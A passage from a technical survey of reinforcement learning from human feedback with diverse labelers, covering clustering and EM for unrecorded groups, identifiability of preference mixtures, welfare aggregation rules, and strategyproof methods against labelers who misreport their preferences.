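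The experiments simulated labels from two groups. For movie reviews, the majority preferred short texts and the minority mostly preferred positive ones. For school mathematics, the majority mostly valued brevity and the minority mostly valued answers that teach by asking questions. The table shows how often the minority's reward was higher than under a policy trained on the true rewards.

| Minority share | Reviews, separate | Reviews, shared | Mathematics, separate | Mathematics, shared |
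|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.4% | 25.3% | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 25.2% | 26.0% | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 31.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

The paper's main reported gain of "up to 20%" is 20 percentage points, in mathematics at a minority share of 5%. Separate rewards did better in mathematics at minority shares of 15% and 20%. They also did much worse at 5% than at 1%, even though the minority provided five times as many labels, so the results probably vary a lot between training runs.

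It is also unclear why the shared layer helped. The researchers used $r=2$ for the reviews and $r=16$ for mathematics. With two groups and $r\ge2$, two of the shared directions can be the two groups' own parameters, so the model allows any pair of linear rewards. For fixed features, maximum likelihood then gives the same estimates as fitting each group separately. The gains may come from how gradient descent trains the extra layer, or from chance.

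The same example contradicts Mukherjee and colleagues' claim that every group's squared error falls in proportion to the total number of comparisons from all groups. That can't hold for a group with a single comparison when the joint estimate is the same as a separate fit. Their proof that sharing beats separate fits also assumes that, for every reward function in the model class, there is some prompt whose responses all differ in reward by at least a fixed positive amount. The class includes the function that gives every response a reward of zero, so no such amount exists.

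## Groups of labelers that the data do not record

Mukherjee and colleagues assumed that developers know each labeler's group, but often nobody recorded it, or nobody knew in advance which differences between people would matter. Suppose that labelers belong to $G$ types, each with its own reward, and the dataset doesn't record the types. If developers can tell which comparisons came from the same person, even through a pseudonym, they can sort people by how they choose. If they can't, very different populations can fit the data equally well, however many comparisons there are.

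### Sorting labelers by their choices

With linked comparisons, Park and colleagues propose training one policy per group when training one per person would be too expensive. They keep the shared features from their joint fit and look for $G$ weight vectors that maximize

$$\sum_{u=1}^N\max_{g\le G}\sum_{i=1}^n\log P_{\theta_g}(y_{ui}).$$

The usual way to search for this maximum starts with $G$ different rewards and repeats two steps.

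1. Assign each labeler to the reward that makes that labeler's choices most probable.
2. Refit each reward to all the comparisons from its labelers.

Neither step can lower the objective, so the procedure eventually stops, though perhaps at a local maximum.

Sorting can work with few comparisons per labeler if the types are distinct. Suppose two types have opposite reward gaps of 1 on every pair, and we already know both rewards. We would put 6.5% of labelers in the wrong group with 10 comparisons each, and 0.4% with 30.

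The guarantee of Park and colleagues is much weaker than this example suggests. With high probability, the average loss over labelers is at most

$$\frac c\gamma\left[\frac{\log(2G/\delta)+rG\log(n/r)}n+\bar b^{\,2}+\dots\right]^{1/4},$$

where the dots stand for two terms that also shrink as $n$ grows. The bias $\bar b$ measures how much labelers differ from their own group. For each labeler, it takes the largest difference, over all candidate rewards, between the average log-likelihood of that labeler's choices and that of the group's choices. More groups make $\bar b$ smaller, because each group can be more uniform, but they also increase the first term. Going from 2 groups to 10 multiplies that term by about five, which can raise the guaranteed loss by a factor of 1.5.

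Without bias, the clustering bound falls as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons. Halving the bound for joint estimation takes only four times as many. For joint estimation, the proof shows that the average log-likelihood is within order $1/n$ of its best value, which gives a squared reward error of order $1/n$ and a loss of order $1/\sqrt n$. For clustering, the proof shows only that the average log-likelihood is within order $1/\sqrt n$ of its best value, and taking the square root gives a loss of order $n^{-1/4}$.

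Park and colleagues give two reasons for the weaker step. First, the same labels determine both the groups and the rewards, so the guarantee must hold for every division of the labelers. Second, the objective contains a maximum over groups, and they bound the objective's distance from its expected value with McDiarmid's inequality, which allows fluctuations of order $1/\sqrt n$.

The first term of the bound doesn't shrink as the number of labelers grows. When types are distinct, the slow rate is probably a weakness of the proof, because assignment errors then fall exponentially with $n$ and each refit is an ordinary regression on about $nN/G$ comparisons.

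The ambiguity also makes pessimism difficult, because developers would need a confidence set for every possible division of the labelers. Park and colleagues use greedy policies instead and assume that the data cover every policy.

### Soft assignments and local optima

Assigning each labeler to a single group can split labelers with identical preferences into separate groups. Suppose all labelers are indifferent between A and B, and each compares them 10 times. Sorting labelers by which action they chose more often gives one group that chose A 62% of the time and another that chose it 38% of the time. The fitted reward gaps are 0.5 and $-0.5$, although every labeler's true gap is zero. With 1,000 comparisons each, the false gaps shrink to about 0.05 in size.

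The *expectation-maximization* (EM) algorithm avoids this by keeping track of how uncertain each assignment is. It maximizes the likelihood of a mixture in which type $g$ makes up a share $s_g$ of labelers. The expectation step computes the probability that labeler $u$ belongs to type $g$:

$$m_{ug}=\frac{s_g\prod_iP_{\theta_g}(y_{ui})}{\sum_k s_k\prod_iP_{\theta_k}(y_{ui})}.$$

The maximization step sets $s_g$ to the average of $m_{ug}$ over labelers and refits each $\theta_g$ to all the comparisons, weighting labeler $u$'s by $m_{ug}$. If two equally common types have reward gaps of 1 and $-1$ between A and B, someone who chose A three times and B once belongs to the first type with probability 88%, which hard assignment would round up to 100%.

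Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the result depends on the starting point. If all types start with the same reward, the first step gives every labeler the same type probabilities, the second fits the pooled reward to every type, and further rounds change nothing. With three types, two of the fitted rewards can also describe one type while the third averages the other two. Running the algorithm from several starting points and keeping the fit with the highest likelihood reduces the risk of these outcomes.

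Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use EM to train one language model per type without separate reward models. Their printed algorithm starts with identical copies of one model, so the copies would stay the same apart from randomness in training. They avoid this by taking the first assignments from K-means, a standard clustering method.

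A test of the method used 1,500 simulated labelers with 32 comparisons each, based on polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. The fitted model that best suited each country was more accurate than a single model for Britain and Pakistan but less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico, with an average gain of about half a percentage point. The gains in reward margin were larger, but a margin also grows when a model becomes more confident without ranking responses any better.

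### MaxMin-RLHF

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) use hard assignment to fit a reward for each group, then train a policy for the worst-off group. They repeatedly find the group with the lowest value under the current policy and train the policy on that group's reward.

In the main experiment, GPT-4 simulated labelers from two groups with different instructions about what to prefer. The training data contained 30 labelers from each group, and by the fourth round the algorithm had assigned every labeler to the correct group. This is an easy test, because all labelers in a group followed the same instructions.

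The experiment also shows that a single reward can predict a minority's choices poorly. When the groups were equal in size, it predicted 70% of the second group's choices. When the first group was ten times as large, it predicted 42%, which is worse than guessing.

The researchers then trained policies based on Tulu2-7B and compared their answers with those of the original model. The table shows the win rates averaged over three pairs of groups.

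| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward, first group ten times as large | 55.0% | 45.4% |

The clustering test used equal groups, so the second row is probably the fairest comparison. In that row, the second group does 4 points worse, but this is weak evidence because each test had only 50 prompts and the averages have standard errors of about 4 points.

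### When each comparison stands alone

None of these methods can group people by their choices if each person supplies only one comparison or if nobody records which comparisons came from the same person. In one example, responses are short, medium or long. Labelers who want long answers prefer each length to the next shorter one by 2 points, and those who want short answers prefer each length to the next longer one by 2 points. The table compares two populations.

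| | 60% want long, 40% want short | 20% want long, 80% don't care |
|---|---|---|
| Choose long over medium | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| Choose medium over short | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| Choose long over short | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Choose medium as the best of three | 11.7% | 29.0% |
| Same person gives the same answer to two long–medium comparisons | 79% | 56% |

All the pairwise rates match because $\sigma(t)+\sigma(-t)=1$, so two people with exactly opposite tastes produce the same average choice rate as two people who are indifferent. In the first population, the 40% who want short answers cancel out 40% who want long ones, leaving a surplus of 20% who want long ones. With linear rewards, pairwise rates can determine at most how much more common each $\theta$ is than $-\theta$.

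The average reward is the same in both populations, but replacing medium answers with long ones makes 40% of people worse off in the first and nobody worse off in the second. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) concludes that no number of anonymous pairwise choices can distinguish lasting differences among people from ties that a forced choice hides. In this example, letting labelers declare a tie would distinguish the two populations.

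Pairwise choices can't identify every population of labelers. Chidambaram and colleagues prove this with an example in which half the labelers have the parameter $\theta$ and half have $-\theta$. Their conclusion that pairwise comparisons are fundamentally insufficient for learning diverse preferences is too strong if there are only a few types of labeler. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that with exactly two Bradley-Terry types and at least five items, the pairwise choice rates determine both types and their shares, except for a set of populations with measure zero.

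Counting equations and unknowns suggests why five items are needed. With $d$ items, two types have $2d-1$ unknowns, and each of the $d(d-1)/2$ pairwise rates gives one equation. Four items give 6 equations for 7 unknowns, while five give 10 equations for 9 unknowns. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so the proof uses algebraic geometry to reduce the question to one numerical example, which the researchers checked by computer.

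Groups with exactly opposite tastes are in the exceptional set, though real groups are unlikely to be. But populations close to the set produce almost the same rates, so telling them apart can take a very large number of labels. The theorem assumes exact rates and covers only two types. It also requires that labelers compare the same few items many times, which rarely happens in reward training.

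### Choosing the best of three

Someone who picks the best of three responses prefers it to both of the others, so each choice gives two comparisons from the same person. About 30 such choices are enough to distinguish the populations in the table by how often people pick the medium response.

Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from Fox and others (2012). In this result, each person's parameter $\theta$ comes from an unknown distribution, which need not consist of a few types. If four conditions hold, one choice from each of infinitely many people determines the whole distribution.

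- Each choice is among at least three items.
- The features of each item vary over an open region that contains zero.
- People's parameters are independent of the items they see.
- The moments of the distribution, such as the averages of $\|\theta\|^2$ and $\|\theta\|^3$, are finite and don't grow too quickly (the *Carleman condition*).

The reason for three items shows up when the items are nearly identical. For a pair with a small feature difference $z$,

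$$P(a\succ a')\approx\frac12+\frac{\mathbb E[\theta^\top z]}4-\frac{\mathbb E[(\theta^\top z)^3]}{48}.$$

Only odd powers appear, so the data don't reveal how widely tastes vary around zero. If one of three items differs from two identical ones by $z$, the chance of choosing it is approximately

$$\frac13+\frac{2\,\mathbb E[\theta^\top z]}9+\frac{\mathbb E[(\theta^\top z)^2]}{27}.$$

The last term identifies the missing second moment, and higher-order terms identify the other moments. Under the Carleman condition, these moments determine the distribution.

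Independence may be the hardest condition to meet in practice. When people write their own prompts, as in PRISM, what they ask about may depend on what they value. The theorem also gives no error rate for a finite number of choices.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-item choices on simulated people of three personality types, two of which had exactly opposite preferences. Each person made one choice. Switching from pairs to triples raised accuracy from 52% to 58% for one of the opposite types and from 55% to 58% for the other, but lowered it from 65% to 63% for the third type. Models trained with known types and plenty of data reached 76% and 77% on the opposite types. Some of the improvement from triples may come from the extra information in each choice.

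### What one policy should aim for

Developers who can't tell users apart may have to serve them all with a single policy. Shirali and colleagues argue that this policy should maximize the average reward across types of user, because comparisons determine each type's reward only up to an additive constant. Suppose one response gives two types rewards of 3 and 0, and another gives both a reward of 1. A rule that maximizes the worse-off type's reward picks the second response. Adding 5 to all of the second type's rewards doesn't change any choice probability, but the rule then picks the first response.

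They prove that, under mild conditions, a rule that combines the types' rewards for each response separately is unaffected by such shifts only if it is a weighted sum plus a constant. Treating people equally then leads to the average. The theorem doesn't cover rules that compare a response with each type's best alternative, because the constants cancel in that comparison.

Comparisons that are not linked by labeler are generally not enough to find the average reward. In the earlier example, 30% of labelers preferred A by 4 points and 70% preferred B by 1, and the pooled reward favored B even though A had the higher average. Shirali and colleagues construct a population in which all responses look equally good in the data even though one has the highest average reward.

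When rewards are linear, comparing nearly identical items partly avoids this problem, because only the average parameter then matters. If the feature difference in the 30/70 example were a tenth as large, labelers would choose A 51.2% of the time, matching the average. Showing that this rate is above 50% by two standard errors would take about 6,800 labels.

Shirali and colleagues also propose collecting two comparisons from each person, using them to estimate how much choice probabilities vary between people, and approximately correcting the pooled likelihood. In a small simulation, the correction brought the policy closer to the best one, especially when they made the correction stronger than the theory suggests. The correction is unreliable when people disagree strongly. In the 30/70 example, average reward gaps of about $-1.9$, $-0.1$ and 2.0 all fit the corrected likelihood exactly,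 but the true average is 0.5.

### Why a direct loss has to discard disagreements

Suppose now that one labeler from each of $G$ equally common types judges every pair. A *direct loss* trains the policy on these labels without fitting a reward model first. It uses the reward gap that the policy implies,

$$h=\frac1\eta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(a'\mid x)}{\pi_0(a'\mid x)}\right],$$

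and should be lowest on average when $h$ equals the average reward gap across types.

Shirali and colleagues found a loss that achieves this using only unanimous labels. If two types have gaps of 4 and $-1$, both choose $a$ 26.4% of the time and both choose $a'$ 1.3% of the time. The odds are about 20 to 1, or $e^3$, where 3 is the sum of the gaps. Logistic regression on the unanimous labels therefore recovers the average gap of 1.5. But the method discards 72% of the pairs in this example, and with 10 indifferent types it would discard 99.8%.

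They prove that with more than three types, every consistent direct loss that depends on the pair only through $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ must ignore pairs on which the types disagree. To see why, let the *slope* for each pattern of answers be the derivative of the loss with respect to $h$ at $h=0$. A consistent loss must have an average slope of zero in every population whose average gap is zero.

Suppose there are four types, one almost certain to choose $a$ and another equally certain to choose $a'$. Their gaps cancel, and every pattern contains a disagreement. If a third type is also nearly certain, the fourth must balance it for the average gap to be zero. To isolate the fourth type, suppose instead that the gaps of the three nearly certain types sum to zero and the fourth type is indifferent. Only two patterns then occur, each half the time, so changing the fourth type's answer must reverse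 the sign of the slope. The same holds for the third type.

Now let the third and fourth types have gaps of 1 and $-1$. The average gap is still zero. If the slope is $g$ when these two types agree, it must be $-g$ when they differ. They agree 39% of the time and differ 61%, so the average slope is about $-0.21g$. The average slope can be zero only if $g=0$, so these patterns provide no information for training the policy. A similar calculation works for any other average gap.

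In a test with Llama-3-8B and three simulated types of labeler, policies trained on unanimous labels agreed with the true average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary training on anonymous labels. Both methods used the same number of pairs, but ordinary training used only one label per pair. For the unanimous labels, the researchers kept drawing answers from all three types until they agreed, which takes 12 labels on average when all three are indifferent.

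Fitting a separate reward for each type of labeler avoids the problem, because every label then helps estimate the reward of the type that gave it. Developers can average these rewards, relabel the pairs with the average and train the policy on the new labels, but they have to train and store $G$ reward models.

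## Combining many labelers' estimates into one policy

Developers who estimate a separate reward for each labeler often still have to train a single policy for everyone. The simplest way to combine the estimates is to average them.

### More labelers or more labels from each

Suppose developers want to know the average reward gap $\bar s$ between two responses in a large population. They draw $N$ labelers at random, and each judges the pair $n$ times. Write $s_u$ for labeler $u$'s true gap and $\hat s_u$ for the estimate. The error of the average has two parts:

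$$\frac1N\sum_u\hat s_u-\bar s=\frac1N\sum_u(s_u-\bar s)+\frac1N\sum_u(\hat s_u-s_u).$$

The first part depends on which people happen to be in the sample, and the second on noise in their labels. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of true gaps between labelers, and $v/n$ the average variance of one labeler's estimate. If the estimates are unbiased, the two parts are uncorrelated and

$$\operatorname{Var}=\frac{\tau^2}N+\frac v{Nn}.$$

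The table divides a budget of 10,000 labels in three ways, with $\tau^2=1$ and $v=20$.

| Labelers | Labels from each | Variance between labelers | Variance from label noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.0100 | 0.002 | 0.0120 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.0010 | 0.002 | 0.0030 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.0021 |

The noise term depends only on the total number of labels, so recruiting more people is always better if recruiting is free. If recruiting and training one labeler costs as much as $c$ labels, the best number of labels per labeler is $\sqrt{cv/\tau^2}$. This is 10 when $c=5$ and 100 when $c=500$.

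### The bias that averaging leaves

The formula assumes unbiased estimates, but maximum likelihood estimates of reward gaps are biased away from zero. For one pair, the bias is approximately $\sinh(s_u)/n$. It shrinks as each labeler provides more labels, but adding labelers doesn't reduce it.

A value of $v=20$ corresponds to a reward gap of about 2.9. With 100 labels from a labeler with this gap, the estimate is too large by about 0.10 on average, excluding the rare samples where all 100 labels agree. If this labeler is typical, the bias adds about 0.01 to the expected squared error, nearly as much as the total variance of 0.012. With 10 labels, all of them agree 58% of the time, which makes the estimate infinite. The average over 1,000 such labelers is then also infinite, so ordinary maximum likelihood cannot achieve the variance of 0.003 in the table.

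*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) contains a bound with the same structure. Several evaluators answer yes or no about each trajectory. The algorithm converts the share of yes answers into a number, then averages these numbers over trajectories. More trajectories reduce the noise, but the bias from the conversion depends on the number of evaluators per trajectory.

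Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described the general difficulty, now called the *incidental-parameter problem*, in 1948. When each new labeler adds a new unknown, errors in estimating those unknowns can bias the estimate of something all labelers share, even as the number of labelers grows. Suppose all labelers have the same reward gap between A and B, but each favors the response on the left to a different degree. Each judges the pair twice, once in each order. If we fit the shared gap together with one left-side preference per labeler, the estimated gap converges to twice the true gap as the number of labelers grows.

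In that example, *conditional likelihood* removes the bias. It uses only the labelers who chose the same response both times, and the share of them who chose A is exactly $\sigma(2s)$, whatever their habits. Three other remedies also apply when the gaps themselves differ:

- A penalty proposed by David Firth in 1993 removes the $1/n$ term. For a single pair, it amounts to adding half a win to each side, so the estimate is always finite.
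- The split-sample jackknife doubles the full estimate and subtracts the average of the estimates from two halves of the data. This also cancels the $1/n$ term, but each half must give a finite estimate.
- A *random-effects* model estimates the distribution of gaps across labelers, for example a normal distribution, without first estimating each gap. It can work with very few labels per person but depends on the assumed shape.

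Firth's penalty works well when the gap is moderate. With 10 labels and a true gap of 1, the average estimate is 1.00. With a true gap of 2.9, it is 2.48, because 10 labels usually contain at most one upset. Developers should therefore recruit widely, but give each labeler enough comparisons, or comparisons between close enough options, to produce a few upsets. Estimating the labelers jointly with shared features also helps, since it leaves fewer unknowns per labeler.

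### Three ways to weigh labelers

Zhong and colleagues combine the value $V_u(\pi)$ that each labeler $u$ gets from a policy $\pi$ in three ways. The *utilitarian* objective is the average of these values, the *Nash* objective is their geometric mean, and the *egalitarian* objective is the smallest value. The table shows how these objectives can rank three responses differently.

| Response | Labeler 1 | Labeler 2 | Average | Geometric mean | Smallest |
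|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |

Park and colleagues use an exponential family instead:

$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(R_1,\dots,R_N)=\frac1\alpha\log\left(\frac1N\sum_ue^{\alpha R_u}\right).$$

At $\alpha=0$ this becomes the average. It approaches the smallest reward as $\alpha\to-\infty$ and the largest as $\alpha\to\infty$. In the example, $\alpha=0$ selects A, $\alpha=-0.1$ selects B and $\alpha=-1$ selects C. Park and colleagues justify the family with six axioms from social choice theory. One of them, which favors transfers from better-off to worse-off people, requires $\alpha\le0$.

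Park and colleagues also combine the labelers' rewards for each trajectory and then average over trajectories, while Zhong and colleagues average each labeler's rewards first and then combine the averages. Suppose a policy gives one labeler a reward of 10 and the other 0 on half the prompts, and the reverse on the rest. Each labeler's average reward is 5, so the egalitarian objective of Zhong and colleagues is 5. Taking the smaller reward for each response and then averaging gives 0.

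For all three objectives, Zhong and colleagues estimate the rewards jointly, build a confidence set for each labeler and choose the policy with the highest worst-case objective over these sets. With high probability, the policy's suboptimality is at most of order $C^*$ times the earlier bound on each labeler's estimation error, where $C^*$ is the largest coverage coefficient of the best policy across labelers. Park and colleagues prove a bound of similar form, with a constant that depends on $\alpha$.

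With $d=1{,}000$, $r=5$ and 10,000 comparisons from each of 1,000 labelers, the bound on the estimation error is about 0.14, ignoring constants, and adding labelers can't bring it below 0.05. This bound is probably too pessimistic for the average reward, because it allows for every labeler's estimate being wrong in the most harmful direction at once, while independent errors largely cancel in an average. The guarantee also covers only the welfare of the $N$ labelers and doesn't account for how well they represent a larger population.

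Zhong and colleagues also prove that the Nash policy is approximately *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other policy can raise one labeler's value by more than a fraction $\epsilon$ without lowering someone else's. Their bound on $\epsilon$ is $N$ times the bound on suboptimality, because a small percentage gain for one of $N$ labelers raises the geometric mean by only about $1/N$ of that percentage. With 1,000 labelers, for example, a 10% gain for one raises the geometric mean by about 0.01%.

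There is little evidence yet on how these objectives work with real labelers. In the 24-labeler simulation by Zhong and colleagues, the Nash policy also had a higher average value and a higher smallest value than the pooled policy. Park and colleagues tried five values of $\alpha$ on summaries of online posts, but they combined ratings of accuracy, coverage and coherence instead of different people's rewards. They present example outputs and do not measure welfare.

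### Zero points and units

Pairwise comparisons determine each labeler's reward only up to an additive constant. The choice of constants can change which policy is best under the Nash and egalitarian objectives, but not under the average.

Zhong and colleagues choose the zero point by adding the same constant $C_0>BL$ to every reward, which keeps all values positive. They acknowledge that the choice can change which policy is best. For example, let $BL=1$ and suppose that, before adding $C_0$, one policy gives two labelers 0.9 and $-0.5$, while another gives both 0.1. With $C_0=1.1$, the geometric means are 1.10 and 1.20, so the second policy ranks higher. With $C_0=5$, they are 5.15 and 5.10, so the first ranks higher. The ranking switches at $C_0=2.3$, and developers cannot use comparisons to decide which side of that value to choose. As $C_0$ grows, the Nash objective's ranking of policies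 approaches the utilitarian ranking.

Shifting the features can change which response is best under the egalitarian objective, even though adding the same constant to every labeler's reward can't. Suppose there is one feature, equal to 1 for response A and 0 for response B, and two labelers with weights 1 and $-1$. The smallest reward is $-1$ for A and 0 for B, so B wins. Subtracting 1 from the feature of both responses leaves the difference between them unchanged, but the smallest reward is now 0 for A and $-1$ for B, so A wins.

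The unit of reward also differs between labelers, because it depends on how noisy their choices are. Suppose two labelers have equally strong but opposite preferences between A and B, and one is half as noisy as the other. Their fitted reward gaps might be 2 and $-1$, so the average favors the less noisy labeler. Rescaling every $\hat\theta_u$ to the same length removes this advantage, but it also removes real differences in how much labelers care.

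| Objective | Can a labeler's zero point change the best policy? | Can a labeler's unit change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Average | No | Yes |
| Geometric mean | Yes | No |
| Smallest value | Yes | Yes |
| Exponential family, $\alpha\ne0$ | Yes | Yes |
| Geometric mean of gains over a reference policy | No | No |

The last row is John Nash's bargaining solution. Park and colleagues mention a version that measures each labeler's gain relative to that labeler's lowest reward. Using the current model as the reference is more natural, but the method then requires a policy that every labeler prefers to the current model, so a single labeler who objects can block any change.

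A baseline can also be used to limit harm. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study a model that chooses between two responses, and measure the model's value to each person relative to choosing by coin flip. They maximize the average value while requiring that nobody fall below a chosen floor. The same policy maximizes a weighted average that gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below the floor.

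One study fitted rewards to the choices of 2,387 people from Community Alignment. Some people did worse than a coin flip under both the utilitarian policy and the pooled reward. A floor at the coin-flip level prevented this but lowered the average utility, and most of the drop came from a small number of people. The floor sets the zero point of each person's utility, but the units still depend on how noisy that person's choices are.

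Zhong and colleagues also describe a method that needs neither zero points nor units. It averages the labelers' choice probabilities and searches for a *von Neumann winner*, a randomized policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons. The method allows cyclic preferences but ignores how strongly people care, beyond their choice probabilities. The guarantee is also weak. With one context, 10 actions, 1,000 labelers and $\delta=5\%$, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 in the preference margin takes about 160 million comparisons per labeler, multiplied by a coverage coefficient.

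### Labelers who try to steer the policy

Every objective so far has assumed honest labels. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study what happens when labelers answer as if they had different rewards to get a policy they like better. A method is *strategyproof* if honest answers are best for each labeler, whatever the others do.

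Maximizing the average reward is not strategyproof, because a labeler can gain by answering dishonestly. Suppose two labelers have parameters $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, response A has features $(1/2,1/2)$, and response B has features $(3/4,0)$. If both labelers answer honestly, A wins with a total reward of $1$ against $3/4$ for B, and the first labeler gets $1/2$. If the first labeler instead answers as if their parameter were $(1,-1)$, the apparent totals are $1/2$ for A and $3/4$ for B. B then wins, and the first labeler's true reward rises to $3/4$. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF.

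One labeler can even eliminate nearly all the achievable welfare. In another example, $N-1$ labelers each put a weight of $B/(N-1)$ on the first feature, and the remaining labeler puts a weight of 1 on the second. Response A has about $L$ of the first feature. Response B has a tiny amount $\epsilon$ of the second and about $L$ of a third feature that nobody cares about. The remaining labeler can make response B win by pretending to put a weight of $B$ on the third feature. This labeler gains $\epsilon$, and the others together lose about $BL$.

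Kleine Buening and colleagues describe the loss in welfare as nearly $BL$, but they define welfare as an average over labelers, which makes the loss about $BL/N$. The example works because the other labelers care so little. When estimates are exact and reports have length at most $B$, one labeler can move the average parameter by at most $2B/N$, so the average loss can't exceed $4BL/N$. With 1,000 labelers, this bound is 0.4% of $BL$. A large group of coordinated labelers is a more serious threat.

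### Why strategyproof methods can perform badly

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, even with unlimited data, every strategyproof method has an average loss of at least $(N-1)/N$ in some problem where rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The proof turns the choice of a policy into an election. Each response has its own feature, so labelers can rank responses in any order. Each labeler assigns a reward of 1 to their favorite, almost 1 to their second choice and almost 0 to the rest. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, if at least three responses can win, the only deterministic strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, which always picks the same labeler's favorite.

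Suppose the dictator slightly prefers A to B, while everyone else ranks B first and A last. Choosing A gives an average reward of about $1/N$, but B would give almost 1. If a rule allows only two responses to win, it fails when everyone prefers a third.

For rules that choose responses at random, Kleine Buening and colleagues use a later theorem by Allan Gibbard, which allows only lotteries over dictatorships and rules restricted to two fixed responses. They construct a problem in which every labeler has a different favorite but all share a second choice. Choosing a random dictator's favorite again gives an average of about $1/N$, while the shared second choice gives almost 1. With enough candidate responses, a rule restricted to two of them will rarely include that second choice.

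### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

To avoid this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and replace the average with a median. If five labelers put weights of $-2$, $-1$, 0.5, 1 and 3 on humor, the average is 0.3 and the median is 0.5. If the first labeler exaggerates their weight to $-20$, the average falls to $-3.3$ but the median doesn't change. Their algorithm has five steps.

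1. Compute a maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta_u$ from each labeler's comparisons.
2. Form a confidence set of plausible parameters around each estimate.
3. Choose one parameter from each set and take the median of each coordinate separately. Repeat this for every possible choice to get a set of plausible medians.
4. Score each policy by its lowest value over this set.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

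The restriction is that the average features $\bar\phi_\pi$ that policies can achieve must form a *hyperrectangle*, so a policy can set any feature to its highest or lowest level without affecting the others. The best policy then depends only on the signs of the median weights. A labeler who wants more humor gains nothing by exaggerating that preference, and pretending to want less can only hurt them.

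The argument fails if features trade off. Suppose A has features $(1,0)$, B has $(0,1)$, and three labelers have parameters $(1.5,1)$, $(1,2)$ and $(3,4)$. The medians of the two coordinates are 1.5 and 2, so B wins. If the first labeler, who prefers A, reports $(3,1)$ instead, the medians become 3 and 2, and A wins.

The assumption is very restrictive for language models. With finitely many prompts, the achievable features can form a hyperrectangle only if they do so for each prompt separately. If 20 features can vary on one prompt, there must be responses for all $2^{20}$ (about a million) combinations of their extreme values, including answers that are both as brief and as detailed as possible. The shared features from joint estimation don't solve this, because the data determine them only up to a rotation, and rotating the axes can change the coordinate-wise median.

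Even with a hyperrectangle, using the median can produce a policy that is worse for every labeler than another available policy. Take three features that can each range from $-1$ to 1, and three labelers with parameters $(3,-1,-1)$, $(-1,3,-1)$ and $(-1,-1,3)$. The median is $(-1,-1,-1)$, so the algorithm sets every feature to $-1$ and each labeler gets a reward of $-1$. Setting every feature to 1 would give each labeler a reward of 1.

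### What the median method guarantees

Estimation errors make the method only approximately strategyproof. They can reverse the sign of a small weight, so labelers may gain by exaggerating to protect the sign they want. With high probability, the gain from misreporting is at most of order

$$\kappa_u\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(N/\delta)}n},\qquad\kappa_u=\max_\pi\|\bar\phi_\pi\|_{\Sigma_u^{-1}}.$$

The coefficient $\kappa_u$ covers every policy, because a dishonest report could lead to any of them. If labelers are honest, the bound on suboptimality is

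$$c\sqrt{\frac{d\log(N/\delta)}N}+c\,N\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(N/\delta)}n}\;\max_u\|\bar\phi_{\pi^*}\|_{\Sigma_u^{-1}}$$

for some constant $c$. The first term is for the difference between the median and the average. The proof claims that this difference shrinks for any distribution of labelers with thin enough tails, but it also needs the population's median and average to be equal. In the three-labeler example, the median stays at $-1$ and the average at $1/3$ in each coordinate, even with a million labelers of each type. Symmetrically distributed weights would be enough for the claim to hold.

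The second term grows with the number of labelers. Ignoring constants, logarithms and coverage, it is no larger than the first term only if $n\ge N^3$. That means 1,000 comparisons from each of 10 labelers, or a million from each of 100. With 10,000 comparisons per labeler, the bound is smallest at about 14 labelers and grows as more are added.

This growth comes from the proof, which replaces the labelers' parameters one at a time and adds up $N$ possible changes in the median. But if no labeler's weight on a feature changes by more than $e$, the median can't change by more than $e$ either. When the data cover all directions evenly, this reduces the factor $N$ to the smaller of $\sqrt d$ and $\sqrt N$. With 10 features and 1,000 labelers, the factor is about 3 instead of 1,000. Covering only the best policy's combination of features isn't enough for this reduction, because a median can take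 different coordinates from different labelers.

Kleine Buening and colleagues give a lower bound of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, which doesn't grow with $N$. When labelers share one reward, adding more of them should reduce the error. If the errors in their estimates are independent and approximately normal, the median of 1,000 estimates has about 1/25 of the error of a single estimate. The algorithm's confidence sets don't reflect this reduction, because they allow for the worst error from every labeler at once.

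Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the method to MDPs by using the features of the states a policy visits. The hyperrectangle assumption then restricts the transitions too. It fails, for example, if a robot has to pass through puddles to reach coins, because the robot can't collect more coins without meeting more puddles.

### Letting a random labeler decide

Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the hyperrectangle by letting people vote on each pair of responses. A vote records only which response a person prefers, so exaggeration has no effect. They prove that a voting rule is strategyproof if it follows unanimous votes and never lowers a response's chance of selection when that response gains votes. One such rule picks a random person for each pair and follows their preference. A single linear model can match the expected value that this rule gives each person, to any desired accuracy, even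 if it can't reproduce each decision.

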